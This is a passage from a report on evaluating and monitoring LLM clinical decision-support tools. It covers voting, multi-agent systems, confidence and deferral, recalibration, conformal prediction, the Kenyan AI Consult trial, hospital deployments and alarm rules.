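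### Majority votes and teams of agents

A simpler method is a majority vote, in which the hospital runs the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the model's word choices, and takes the most common answer. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, independently on each run. A majority of nine runs will be right about 90% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 27% of the time, because voting favors the model's more frequent answer even when it is wrong.

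Gains from repeated runs on clinical tasks have been small. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of clinical prediction, voting over ten samples improved Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-OSS-20B by less than 1 point on each of two measures. In *ClinicalAgents* (2026), increasing the number of runs from three to seven raised the average score by 0.001 and multiplied the cost by 2.4.

Other systems have several agents discuss a case or divide the work. They usually do better than a single answer but use far more computation. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, the plain model used 14,576 tokens per simulated case, while three versions of an agent system used 92,954 to 168,957. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Consilium* that such systems tend to change the number of answers, the prompts and the available information at once,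 so a better score doesn't show that the discussion helped.

A fair comparison gives a single agent the same amount of computation as a team. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team made up of a planner, an agent that acted, and a critic. Both versions used a frozen 7-billion-parameter model to carry out simulated household tasks. Software searched for better prompts for both, with the same total number of model calls.

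The team completed 76.9% of 134 tasks and the single agent completed 75.4%. The team completed nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent completed seven that the team failed, which is no evidence of a real difference (p = 0.80). In this final test, the team used 32.2 calls per task and the single agent used 18.0, so their budgets were equal only during the prompt search. The 95% confidence interval for the team's lead runs from about −4 to +7 points, so a moderate benefit from using a team is still possible. A larger model might also play the three roles better.

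Tests outside medicine gave mostly similar results. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on three of four tasks. But debate did no better than a majority vote over nine independent answers, and on one task it did 2.3 points worse. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single agents matched or beat the teams. *PACE* (2026) reported that debate did have an advantage over a single agent when both were limited to 100 tokens, but that limit cut off the reasoning in both designs.

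Some clinical results, however, favor a well-designed division of work over repeated runs. *ClinicalAgents* reports that its system scored 0.511, compared with 0.458 for a vote over seven runs of a simpler system, and used about 22% as many tokens as the vote. This is one team's test of its own product.

The clearest benefit comes from splitting up unrelated tasks. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* compared a single agent that handled a whole batch of clinical tasks with a system that gave each task to a separate agent. As the batch grew from five tasks to 80, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 16.6% for the single agent and from 90.6% to 65.3% for the separate agents. Each separate agent processed less irrelevant text, and the system used up to 65 times fewer tokens. A hospital could get much of this benefit by sending one task per request. For a single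 difficult case, it should try improving the prompt and generating several answers before paying for multiple agents.

### Signs that an answer may be wrong

Combined models still give some wrong answers, so a hospital may also want to defer uncertain cases, which means passing them to a clinician without an answer. Deferral needs a confidence measure that is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

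Stated confidence is the easiest measure to collect, because any model can be prompted to give a percentage with its answer. But the model generates that percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, and may write "90%" for nearly every case. Earlier tests also give reason to doubt stated confidence. When Guo and colleagues removed the right answer from difficult cases, GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" only a quarter of the time.

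Agreement between samples estimates confidence from the same repeated runs used for a majority vote. If four of five runs give the same diagnosis, the confidence is 0.8. For free-text answers, a person or another LLM has to decide which answers mean the same thing. This method detects unstable answers but not consistent errors. The model in the earlier example is always right on 80% of cases, always wrong on 10%, and right half the time on the rest. If each question has two possible answers and the hospital defers every case on which five runs disagree, it would defer about 94 of 1,000 cases. Errors would fall from about 150 to about 103. The 100 cases that the model always gets wrong would not be deferred, because all five runs would give the same wrong answer.

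Token probabilities come from the model itself and need only one run. They suit short answers, because the probability of a "yes" or "no" token directly measures the model's confidence. In a long answer, the probabilities also reflect the choice of words. A model might divide its probability between "kidney infection" and "pyelonephritis", which mean the same thing, so the probability of either term would understate its confidence in the diagnosis. Some vendors don't provide these probabilities.

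Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 study as evidence that withholding uncertain answers can make diagnosis from medical text more reliable, but they don't report how large the benefit was or which confidence measure worked best. Even a strong result for one model and task would be weak evidence about others, so a hospital should compare the measures on its own test cases. It can calculate an AUC for each measure, which here is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. A measure that scores 50% is useless for deciding which cases to pass to clinicians. Choosing the most fluent explanation is not a safe substitute for measuring confidence. Bokov and colleagues also cite a study in which LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained significant errors.

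### Correcting confidence with local cases

If a model is right only 80% of the time when its confidence score is 95%, the hospital can correct the score without changing the model. This is called recalibration, and it requires local cases with known answers. The usual methods work on log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the confidence score.

- Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one constant. With a constant of 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, while 50% stays at 50%.
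- Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, so it can also correct a model whose confidence is too high or too low throughout.
- Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down as confidence rises. It can correct more complicated errors but needs the most cases.

The choice between temperature scaling and Platt scaling can matter a great deal. Boulanger's intensive care system, which is not an LLM, combines three models that predict deterioration, two of them neural networks. Both networks ranked patients nearly as well as the full system, but even after temperature scaling, their predicted risks were off by an average of 33 and 37 percentage points. Training had shifted all their log-odds by roughly the same amount. Temperature scaling only divides the log-odds, so it can't undo that shift, but Platt scaling can because it also adds a constant.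 The combined system had an average error of only 0.1 points, mostly because combining the three models had already corrected their risks.

None of these methods changes how the cases rank by confidence, except that isotonic regression can create ties. Recalibration therefore can't help a measure that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones, though it does adjust the scores so that about 90% of answers given 90% confidence are right.

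### Choosing which cases to defer

Suppose a model is right on 80% of 1,000 cases. A hospital sets a confidence threshold that passes 300 of them to clinicians, and the model is right on 91% of the other 700. The hospital then moves the model to a second site and keeps the threshold.

| | First site | Second site, same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cases deferred | 300 | 150 |
| Cases the model answers | 700 | 850 |
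| Accuracy on those cases | 91% | 82% |
| Errors in the model's answers | 63 | 153 |

At the first site, deferring 300 cases to clinicians reduces the model's errors from 200 to 63. The model would have been wrong on 137 (46%) of the deferred cases. At the second site, the model makes 153 errors on the cases it answers, more than twice as many, even though the software and threshold are the same.

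These figures leave out the clinicians' mistakes. If clinicians are right on 90% of the deferred cases, they add 30 errors at the first site and 15 at the second, for totals of 93 and 168. The first site also needs enough staff time to review 300 cases. A threshold that sends clinicians more cases than they can review properly may not prevent many errors.

Staff at the second site could notice part of the problem before they know any correct answers, because the share of deferred cases has halved. They should investigate a sudden change in that share. But a stable share doesn't prove that the model is safe, since it could be just as confident as before and wrong more often.

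To set a new threshold, the hospital sorts its local test cases by confidence and finds the level above which the model is accurate enough. With 300 test cases and a 30% deferral rate, the model would answer 210, and an accuracy of 91% on those would be uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. As with a prompt, the hospital should check the chosen threshold on new cases, and it should also check which patients are deferred. If most deferred patients speak a minority language, they may wait longer for a decision.

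### A threshold that almost never raised an alert

Boulanger's study shows how an alert threshold can fail even when the rest of the system works. On patients whose data was not used in training, the system ranked risk fairly well and its predicted risks were accurate, but at the software's fixed alert threshold of 0.72, the F1 score was only 0.078. In an earlier measurement, just 621 of 160,748 five-minute periods reached the threshold, and the system missed 87% of the stays in which a patient deteriorated.

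The 72% threshold was far too high for these patients. Deterioration followed within 12 hours in only 4.4% of the five-minute periods, so a well-calibrated system would rarely predict a risk that high. The threshold with the best F1 (about 0.31) was 0.153. It caught 35.2% of the periods before a deterioration, and 27.9% of its alerts were correct. To catch 90% of these periods, the threshold had to drop to 0.023, where about one alert in 12 was correct.

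Nobody had fitted the 0.72 threshold to any group of patients, so this is an illustration rather than a true test of transfer, and the study doesn't show how far off a properly chosen threshold would be in a new hospital. But a hospital that uses a vendor's default threshold could be in the same position, and a system that raises few alarms is less likely to attract complaints than one that raises too many.

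Another test in the same study shows that calibration can also worsen. Boulanger trained the system on earlier years at the Boston hospital and tested it on the most recent ones, where the share of periods before a deterioration had risen to 6.0%. The system's ability to rank periods by risk barely changed, with an AUC of 0.817. The average error in predicted risk was 1.9 percentage points, which is small in absolute terms but nearly a third of the average risk. Refitting the final stage on the newer data reduced the error to almost zero. Both periods came from one medical centre, so the test provides little evidence about how well the system would work at another.

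Boulanger concludes that every site has to derive its own threshold. This is right for a threshold chosen to maximise F1, catch a fixed share of patients or fit the available staff time, since these depend on local cases. But by his own formula, a threshold based on the relative harm of missed deteriorations and false alarms is an exception, because it doesn't depend on how common deterioration is. If a missed deterioration is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold for a calibrated risk is 1 / (1 + 5), or about 0.17.

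The same reasoning applies to deferral. If a hospital considers a missed error as bad as the work of ten clinician reviews, and a review reliably catches the error, it should defer any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Other sites can use the same rule, provided that each site first recalibrates the confidence scores and weighs errors against reviews in the same way.

### Sets of answers with a target hit rate

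Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a percentage. The size of the set is adjusted so that it includes the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. The basic version works with any frozen model that can score each possible answer.

Suppose a hospital sets aside 99 local cases with known diagnoses for calibration. It scores each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. The position of the cut-off is (number of cases + 1) × target, rounded up. With a target of 0.9, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score.

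If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. For a breathless patient, the model might give pneumonia 0.60, heart failure 0.25, a blood clot in the lung 0.10 and other conditions 0.05. The set would be pneumonia and heart failure. When a set contains only one diagnosis, the hospital could show it to the doctor as the answer, and it could defer all other cases.

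If the new patient is like the 99 others, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the original scores, in which case the set includes the right diagnosis. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets.

Even without a move, the 90% is only an average over all the samples of 99 cases that the hospital might have drawn. For any one sample, the true rate will usually be between about 83% and 95%. The 90% is also an average over patients, so the rate could be 94% for nine-tenths of them and 54% for the rest, who might be those who don't speak the local language. Sets with a single diagnosis have no 90% guarantee of their own, so a hospital that shows only these to doctors has to measure their accuracy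 separately. The method also gives no special protection against dangerous omissions, such as the blood clot in the example.

Domain shift removes the guarantee because the new patients no longer resemble the calibration cases. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example with kidney disease models that are not LLMs. The prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They did so 97% of the time on the original data, but only 22% to 25% of the time on MIMIC hospital records. One model gave a single answer for every MIMIC patient and was wrong for about three quarters of them, so small sets do not show that a model is performing well.

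The paper recommends tracking the hit rate as a warning of domain shift. This is sensible, but a hospital can't calculate the rate until it knows the right answers, which may take weeks.

The guarantee can also fail when the patients stay the same but the model's settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed the temperature and quantization of eight language models after calibration. Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Tests that kept the calibration settings substantially overstated the hit rate under changed settings, though the effect varied between models and question sets. A hospital that compresses a model to fit its own machines should therefore calibrate the compressed version.

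### Restoring the guarantee after a move

The most dependable remedy is to recalibrate with cases from the new hospital. In the example, 99 labelled cases would be enough to set a new cut-off, far fewer than retraining would need. The cases should be recent and consecutive. The hospital also has to replace them as its patients, records or model settings change, since a cut-off based on last winter's patients may not work in summer.

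If local labels are scarce, the hospital can give more weight to the older calibration cases that look most like its own. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing embeddings of the prompts. When the subject changed on a general exam benchmark, its prediction sets included the right answer more reliably than the standard method's. The main risk in a hospital is that similar text can have different right answers. If the new hospital defines sepsis more broadly, the closest old cases will still have labels based on the old definition, and weighting can't correct that. Weighting also can't help with dialysis patients if the old hospital had none.

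*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) covers unknown changes in the mix of patient groups. A second model estimates which group each new case belongs to, and the method adjusts the cut-off to match. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates, which the hospital would also have to check. The method can produce larger sets than necessary, particularly when the shift is mild. On the paper's language task, both the standard and adapted methods averaged close to the target, but the standard method's results varied more.

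If the hospital defers every case whose prediction set contains more than one diagnosis, larger sets mean more deferred cases. After a move to a hospital with unfamiliar patients, a properly recalibrated system might defer half of the cases there, which would accurately reflect how limited the model is in that setting without a clinician.

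## Trials and monitoring in live care

A well-calibrated model with a sensible deferral threshold can still fail to help patients, because clinicians decide what to do with its advice. Measuring the benefit requires a study in which clinicians see the model's output. The best evidence of this kind comes from a randomized trial in Kenya.

### The Kenyan trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a tool called AI Consult in 16 clinics around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private network. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, treat the patients there. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the tool and 51 to use the same record system without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

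AI Consult runs automatically as the officers fill in the record. Software sends the entries, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, which returns comments and a colour. Green means no problem, yellow a minor issue and red a critical concern. The officer can accept, change or ignore the advice. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study covering 39,849 visits, Penda chose the colours to limit the mental effort of using the tool.

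The developers adapted GPT-4o for Kenya without retraining it. They wrote a prompt that directs it towards the national treatment guidelines, sets the severity threshold for each colour and includes worked examples. They also tailored the tool to local diseases and Penda's own protocols. The trial compared this adapted tool with no tool, so it can't show how much the local instructions contributed.

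The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants phoned the patients, and physicians who didn't know the patient's group judged each reported event. The odds ratios in the table adjust for differences between clinics and officers. A ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the tool.

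| Outcome | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 17 patients | 14 patients | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 79 of 170 (46%) | 61 of 145 (42%) | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |

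The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted ratio favored the tool, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. The researchers randomized officers rather than patients, and one clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If clinics with more failures also had more AI patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment is reasonable, but the apparent benefit depends on it and could still be due to chance.

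The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but they estimated about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range 13 fewer to 1 more). A count of 94 failures can vary by about 19 in either direction through chance alone. Reliably detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients, by the usual sample-size formula and the paper's own allowance for patients who share an officer. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000.

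The paper says the failure rate was lower than expected, but the control group's rate matched the 2.0% the researchers had planned for. Their assumption about the size of the benefit was optimistic.

Rare harms are just as hard to rule out. Reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events among 4,693 patients to the tool. Even if they were right every time, that result is compatible with the tool causing a serious adverse event in up to about 1 in 1,600 patients. The abstract describes the tool as safe, but the discussion states that the trial did not establish that care was equally safe with and without it.

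The clearest improvement was in the records. An expert panel rated 2,000 visits. When officers had the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. If half of the unassisted diagnoses reached a given rating, an odds ratio of 1.74 would raise that share to about 64%. The University of Birmingham put this finding in the headline of its press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

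That headline overstates the evidence. The tool let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the better notes may contain the model's wording without any change in treatment. Prescribing did not clearly improve, and in each group only about 5% of patients classified as at risk of diabetes were tested for it. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run, but the researchers added this analysis after the trial. The comparison also leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

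The clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so they may have had less room to improve than a hospital without such checks. It would be risky to assume the same result in a public rural clinic or a European hospital.

### Use and errors in hospitals

Hospitals have mostly introduced LLMs to find and summarise information in patient records. Doctors may base decisions on these summaries, although finding and summarising information is not decision support in itself. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that runs on a Belgian university hospital's own machines. It uses Qwen3-235B and retrieves patient data, local documents and medical literature.

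In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with the assistant, or about 17 each. After the hospital made it available to everyone, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations in five months, or about 3 per user per month. The later rate is somewhat too low if many users joined late, and the pilot physicians were probably unusually keen. More than half of the clinicians still used the assistant at least weekly.

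Feedback fell after the pilot, and Yuksel concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring as well as voluntary reports. Feedback can fall because users report a smaller share of errors. If they report one error in ten during a pilot and one in fifty later, reports fall by 80% even if the model makes just as many errors.

Adoption can also be uneven. Stanford's record assistant, ChatEHR, had 1,450 users among roughly 7,000 eligible clinicians by mid-January, according to a story in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026). Reviewers of its output would learn little about the care given by the other four-fifths.

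A Mount Sinai study, released as a preprint in August 2026, looked for invented details in summaries from Epic IP Insights, a tool built into the Epic record system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises the results. The study covered 706 summaries across seven hospitals. An automated detector split 671 of them into 40,452 statements and flagged 11.79% as invented, or about seven of the 60 statements in an average summary.

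The figure depends on a detector that the researchers validated on only five summaries. It agreed with physicians on 97% of the 295 statements in them, but a detector that never flagged anything would score nearly 90% if about one statement in ten were invented. Five summaries are also too few to represent seven hospitals. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* tested six other models and found that LLM graders missed some invented details, flagged others that did not exist, and agreed rather poorly with radiologists.

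Human reviewers have found much lower rates elsewhere. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from LLM-written notes and found invented content in 1.47%. They judged 44% of those errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. The difference from Mount Sinai's rate doesn't show which product is safer, because the study involved a different task and counted sentences, each of which can contain several facts.

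The Epic tool also drew on an average of only 5.8% of each patient's notes. Many hospital notes repeat one another, so leaving most of them out could be sensible, though Yesil Science calls it cherry-picking. How often the tool missed something important would be a more useful measure. When researchers generated a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of pairs, so two doctors could start work on the same patient with different information.

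In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the tool with little checking. The article presents this as a sign of distrust, but that share would be worryingly high if even half of the flagged statements were really invented.

### An emergency department where use fell

Shaked, a system that combines several LLMs, suggests diagnoses and treatments in the emergency departments of Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study published in *Nature Medicine*. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the system.

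Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The developers claim much larger gains in Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), where they say Shaked shortened the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. Those claims concern a longer period and partly different measures, but the study's parallel unit gives a fairer comparison because other changes in the hospital would affect both units.

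Doctors' use of Shaked fell from 68% to 30%. Yesil says this happened across the study period and attributes it to tiredness, because each additional hour on shift lowered the odds that a doctor would open the system by 28%. But these could be two separate trends, since doctors may lose interest in a new tool over four weeks and may also use it less late in the day. If 68% of doctors used it at the start of a shift, the hourly decline alone would reduce use to about 29% after five hours, so the reported fall may have occurred within shifts.

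Tiredness is a plausible reason for doctors using Shaked less late in a shift, but they may also see fewer new patients then or have less time for each. Use also varied by type of decision, with the odds of opening Shaked about three times as high for radiology consultations. A hospital should therefore record use by hour and by type of decision. Training might help if doctors gradually lose interest, while showing the advice without an extra click might help if they stop using Shaked when busy.

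### Why silent-test accuracy may not carry over

A silent test measures the model's answers, but results in live care also depend on what clinicians do when they disagree with the model. Suppose clinicians working without the model are right in 800 of 1,000 cases and the model is right in 850. Both are right in 720 cases, only the model in 130, only the clinicians in 80, and neither in 70.

| What clinicians do when only one side is right | Correct decisions |
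|---|---|
| Always keep their own answer | 800 |
| Switch to the model's answer 20% of the time | 810 |
| Always switch | 850 |
| Switch in 80% of cases when the model is right, 20% when it is wrong | 888 |
| Switch in 20% of cases when the model is right, 80% when it is wrong | 762 |

The same model can therefore add 88 correct decisions or remove 38. Clinicians need to recognise when the model is right, and a silent test can't measure whether they do.

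Officers in the Kenyan trial often followed only part of the model's advice. Expert reviewers examined 1,000 of the model's red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Officers ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so they had followed some or all of it in at least 484 of the 716.

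These reviews covered only red alerts. A green light on a dangerous plan could do more harm, because it might reassure an officer who had doubts. Measuring that would require reviewing a sample of green cases as well.

The opposite problem is that clinicians can trust a model too much. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied summaries for 100 general medicine admissions in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*. According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review), residents edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors then found more errors in the AI summaries. The residents missed those errors, but editing less doesn't prove that they read the AI summaries less carefully, since those drafts may have needed fewer changes in style.

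Editing can also remove useful material. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes by hand and also edited LLM drafts. The edited notes scored 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, below the drafts (4.34) but above the handwritten notes (4.03). The loss is small, but it means reviewers should score both the model's draft and the final note.

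Finally, clinicians may write notes differently once they know a model will read them. They may paste in its suggestions, add details to make an alert disappear, or write less because they expect a summary. If a model suggests pneumonia in the morning and the doctor copies the suggestion into the notes, that evening the model may treat it as the doctor's independent judgement and become more confident in the diagnosis. The Kenyan trial shows that notes changed, but it did not measure whether this affected the model's later answers.

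### Changes over time and model updates

A good result in live care applies to a particular model, prompt and period. The Kenyan trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and hospitals could buy much newer models by the time the paper appeared. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to do better and describe their results as a benchmark for that time. Newer versions will probably have better general medical knowledge, but they could still raise more red alerts or follow the Kenyan instructions less closely.

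Some products keep using an old model. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an Epic summary tool at UC San Diego that used the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 with one fixed prompt. The model could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. Keeping the same version makes results easier to reproduce, but patients, templates and guidelines keep changing.

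A hospital should keep a fixed set of local test cases and run both the old and new versions of the model on them before any update goes live. It should do the same when someone changes the prompt, the retrieved documents or a note template. Reviewers should check which answers changed, not just the total score. The team also needs to add recent cases regularly, since a set from 2025 won't include a drug or template introduced in 2026.

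Small configuration errors can also change who has access to a tool. During the Kenyan trial, a mistake in the record system temporarily gave some officers in the control group access to AI Consult. Outside a trial, a similar mistake could show a tool to untrained staff or hide it from those who rely on it. Logs should therefore record the model version, who saw each answer and what they did next.

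### Reviewing a random sample

Regular review should start from a random sample of all outputs, not from complaints or alerts. At least two clinicians should judge each case independently. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, sets this minimum for expert review. The reviewers should not know whether the model or a colleague wrote the text, or whether the treating clinician followed the advice.

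In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital reviewed 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which ones were AI-generated. The AI and physician versions had the same median total score, 14 out of 15. But 95.5% of the physicians' summaries were trusted by both of their reviewers, compared with only 85.3% of the AI summaries, and nine AI summaries were rejected outright. The review form should ask whether the reader would rely on the text, because a high score for concise writing can hide a dangerous omission.

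A high average score can hide a small share of very poor notes in a live programme. DIHI (2026), Duke's health innovation institute, reports that a tool summarising patients' social needs at discharge had produced notes for 13,491 hospitalizations since November 2025. Clinicians' average scores stayed above 4.75 out of 5 in every category. These scores are encouraging, but the average would still be 4.76 if 6% of the notes, or about 800, scored 1 and the rest scored 5. A monthly report should show the number of very low scores next to the average.

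Reviewing the model's answers is slow because someone has to establish the right answer, but the hospital can every day track case mix, the share of cases deferred and how often clinicians open or follow the advice. For example, if a rise in rare cases lowered accuracy, the hospital would see the change in case mix well before reviewers had graded enough answers to confirm the drop.

### A weekly alarm

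Suppose reviewers grade 50 random cases a week and expect 85% to be right. The standard error, the typical amount by which a weekly score varies by chance, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 50) = 0.05, or about 5 percentage points

An alarm set three standard errors below 85% accuracy has a threshold of about 70%, so it goes off when 34 or fewer of the 50 answers are right. If accuracy stays at 85%, this will happen about once in ten years.

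An alarm with so few false alarms is slow to detect a real drop in accuracy. If accuracy falls to 75%, the alarm goes off in only about one week in six, so there is a 34% chance that it will not have gone off after six weeks and a 12% chance after twelve. In a hospital where the model answers 1,000 cases a week, six weeks at the lower accuracy would mean about 600 additional wrong answers.

| Alarm rule | Goes off at | False alarms at 85% accuracy | Chance of detecting a fall to 75% |
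|---|---|---|---|
| One week, three standard errors | 34 or fewer of 50 right | About once in 10 years | 16% each week |
| One week, two standard errors | 37 or fewer of 50 right | About once in 8 months | 49% each week |
| Four weeks combined, three standard errors | 154 or fewer of 200 right | About once in 40 years | 77% after four weeks |

A hospital could reasonably use the last two rules together. A false alarm every eight months means some extra reviewing, which is better than missing a real fall for three months. The primary care study described earlier paid $12.50 per review. At that rate, two reviewers for each of 50 cases would cost $1,250 a week.

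None of these rules protects against rare, severe errors. If 1% of answers could seriously injure a patient, a weekly sample of 50 answers would contain none of them about 60% of the time. Staff therefore need a quick way to report such errors, and one confirmed report should start an investigation the same day.

### When to switch the tool off

Before launch, the hospital should write a rule for when to switch the tool off and name someone who can act on it without waiting for a committee. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial. The researchers had to report serious adverse events to the board within 48 hours. Few hospitals need a board that formal for every tool, but the person who decides shouldn't be someone whose project depends on keeping the tool running.

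One possible rule has two parts. After a confirmed error in the worst harm grade, staff stop using the tool for that type of case until they find the cause. After a weekly alarm, reviewers quickly grade another 150 random cases, and staff switch the tool off if it got fewer than 80% right. This check would switch it off about 90% of the time if accuracy had fallen to 75%, and wrongly about 4% of the time if accuracy were still 85%.

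Switching off a tool also has drawbacks. Clinicians who have relied on it for a year may be less practised at working without it, a risk Agweyu and colleagues also raise. Some may turn to another product. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that OpenEvidence, an outside platform for clinicians, had 703,265 monthly users in the United States by June 2026, and that about half of their queries concerned clinical decisions. A hospital that turns off its own tool should tell staff what to use instead, because its reviewers can't check answers that clinicians get on their phones.
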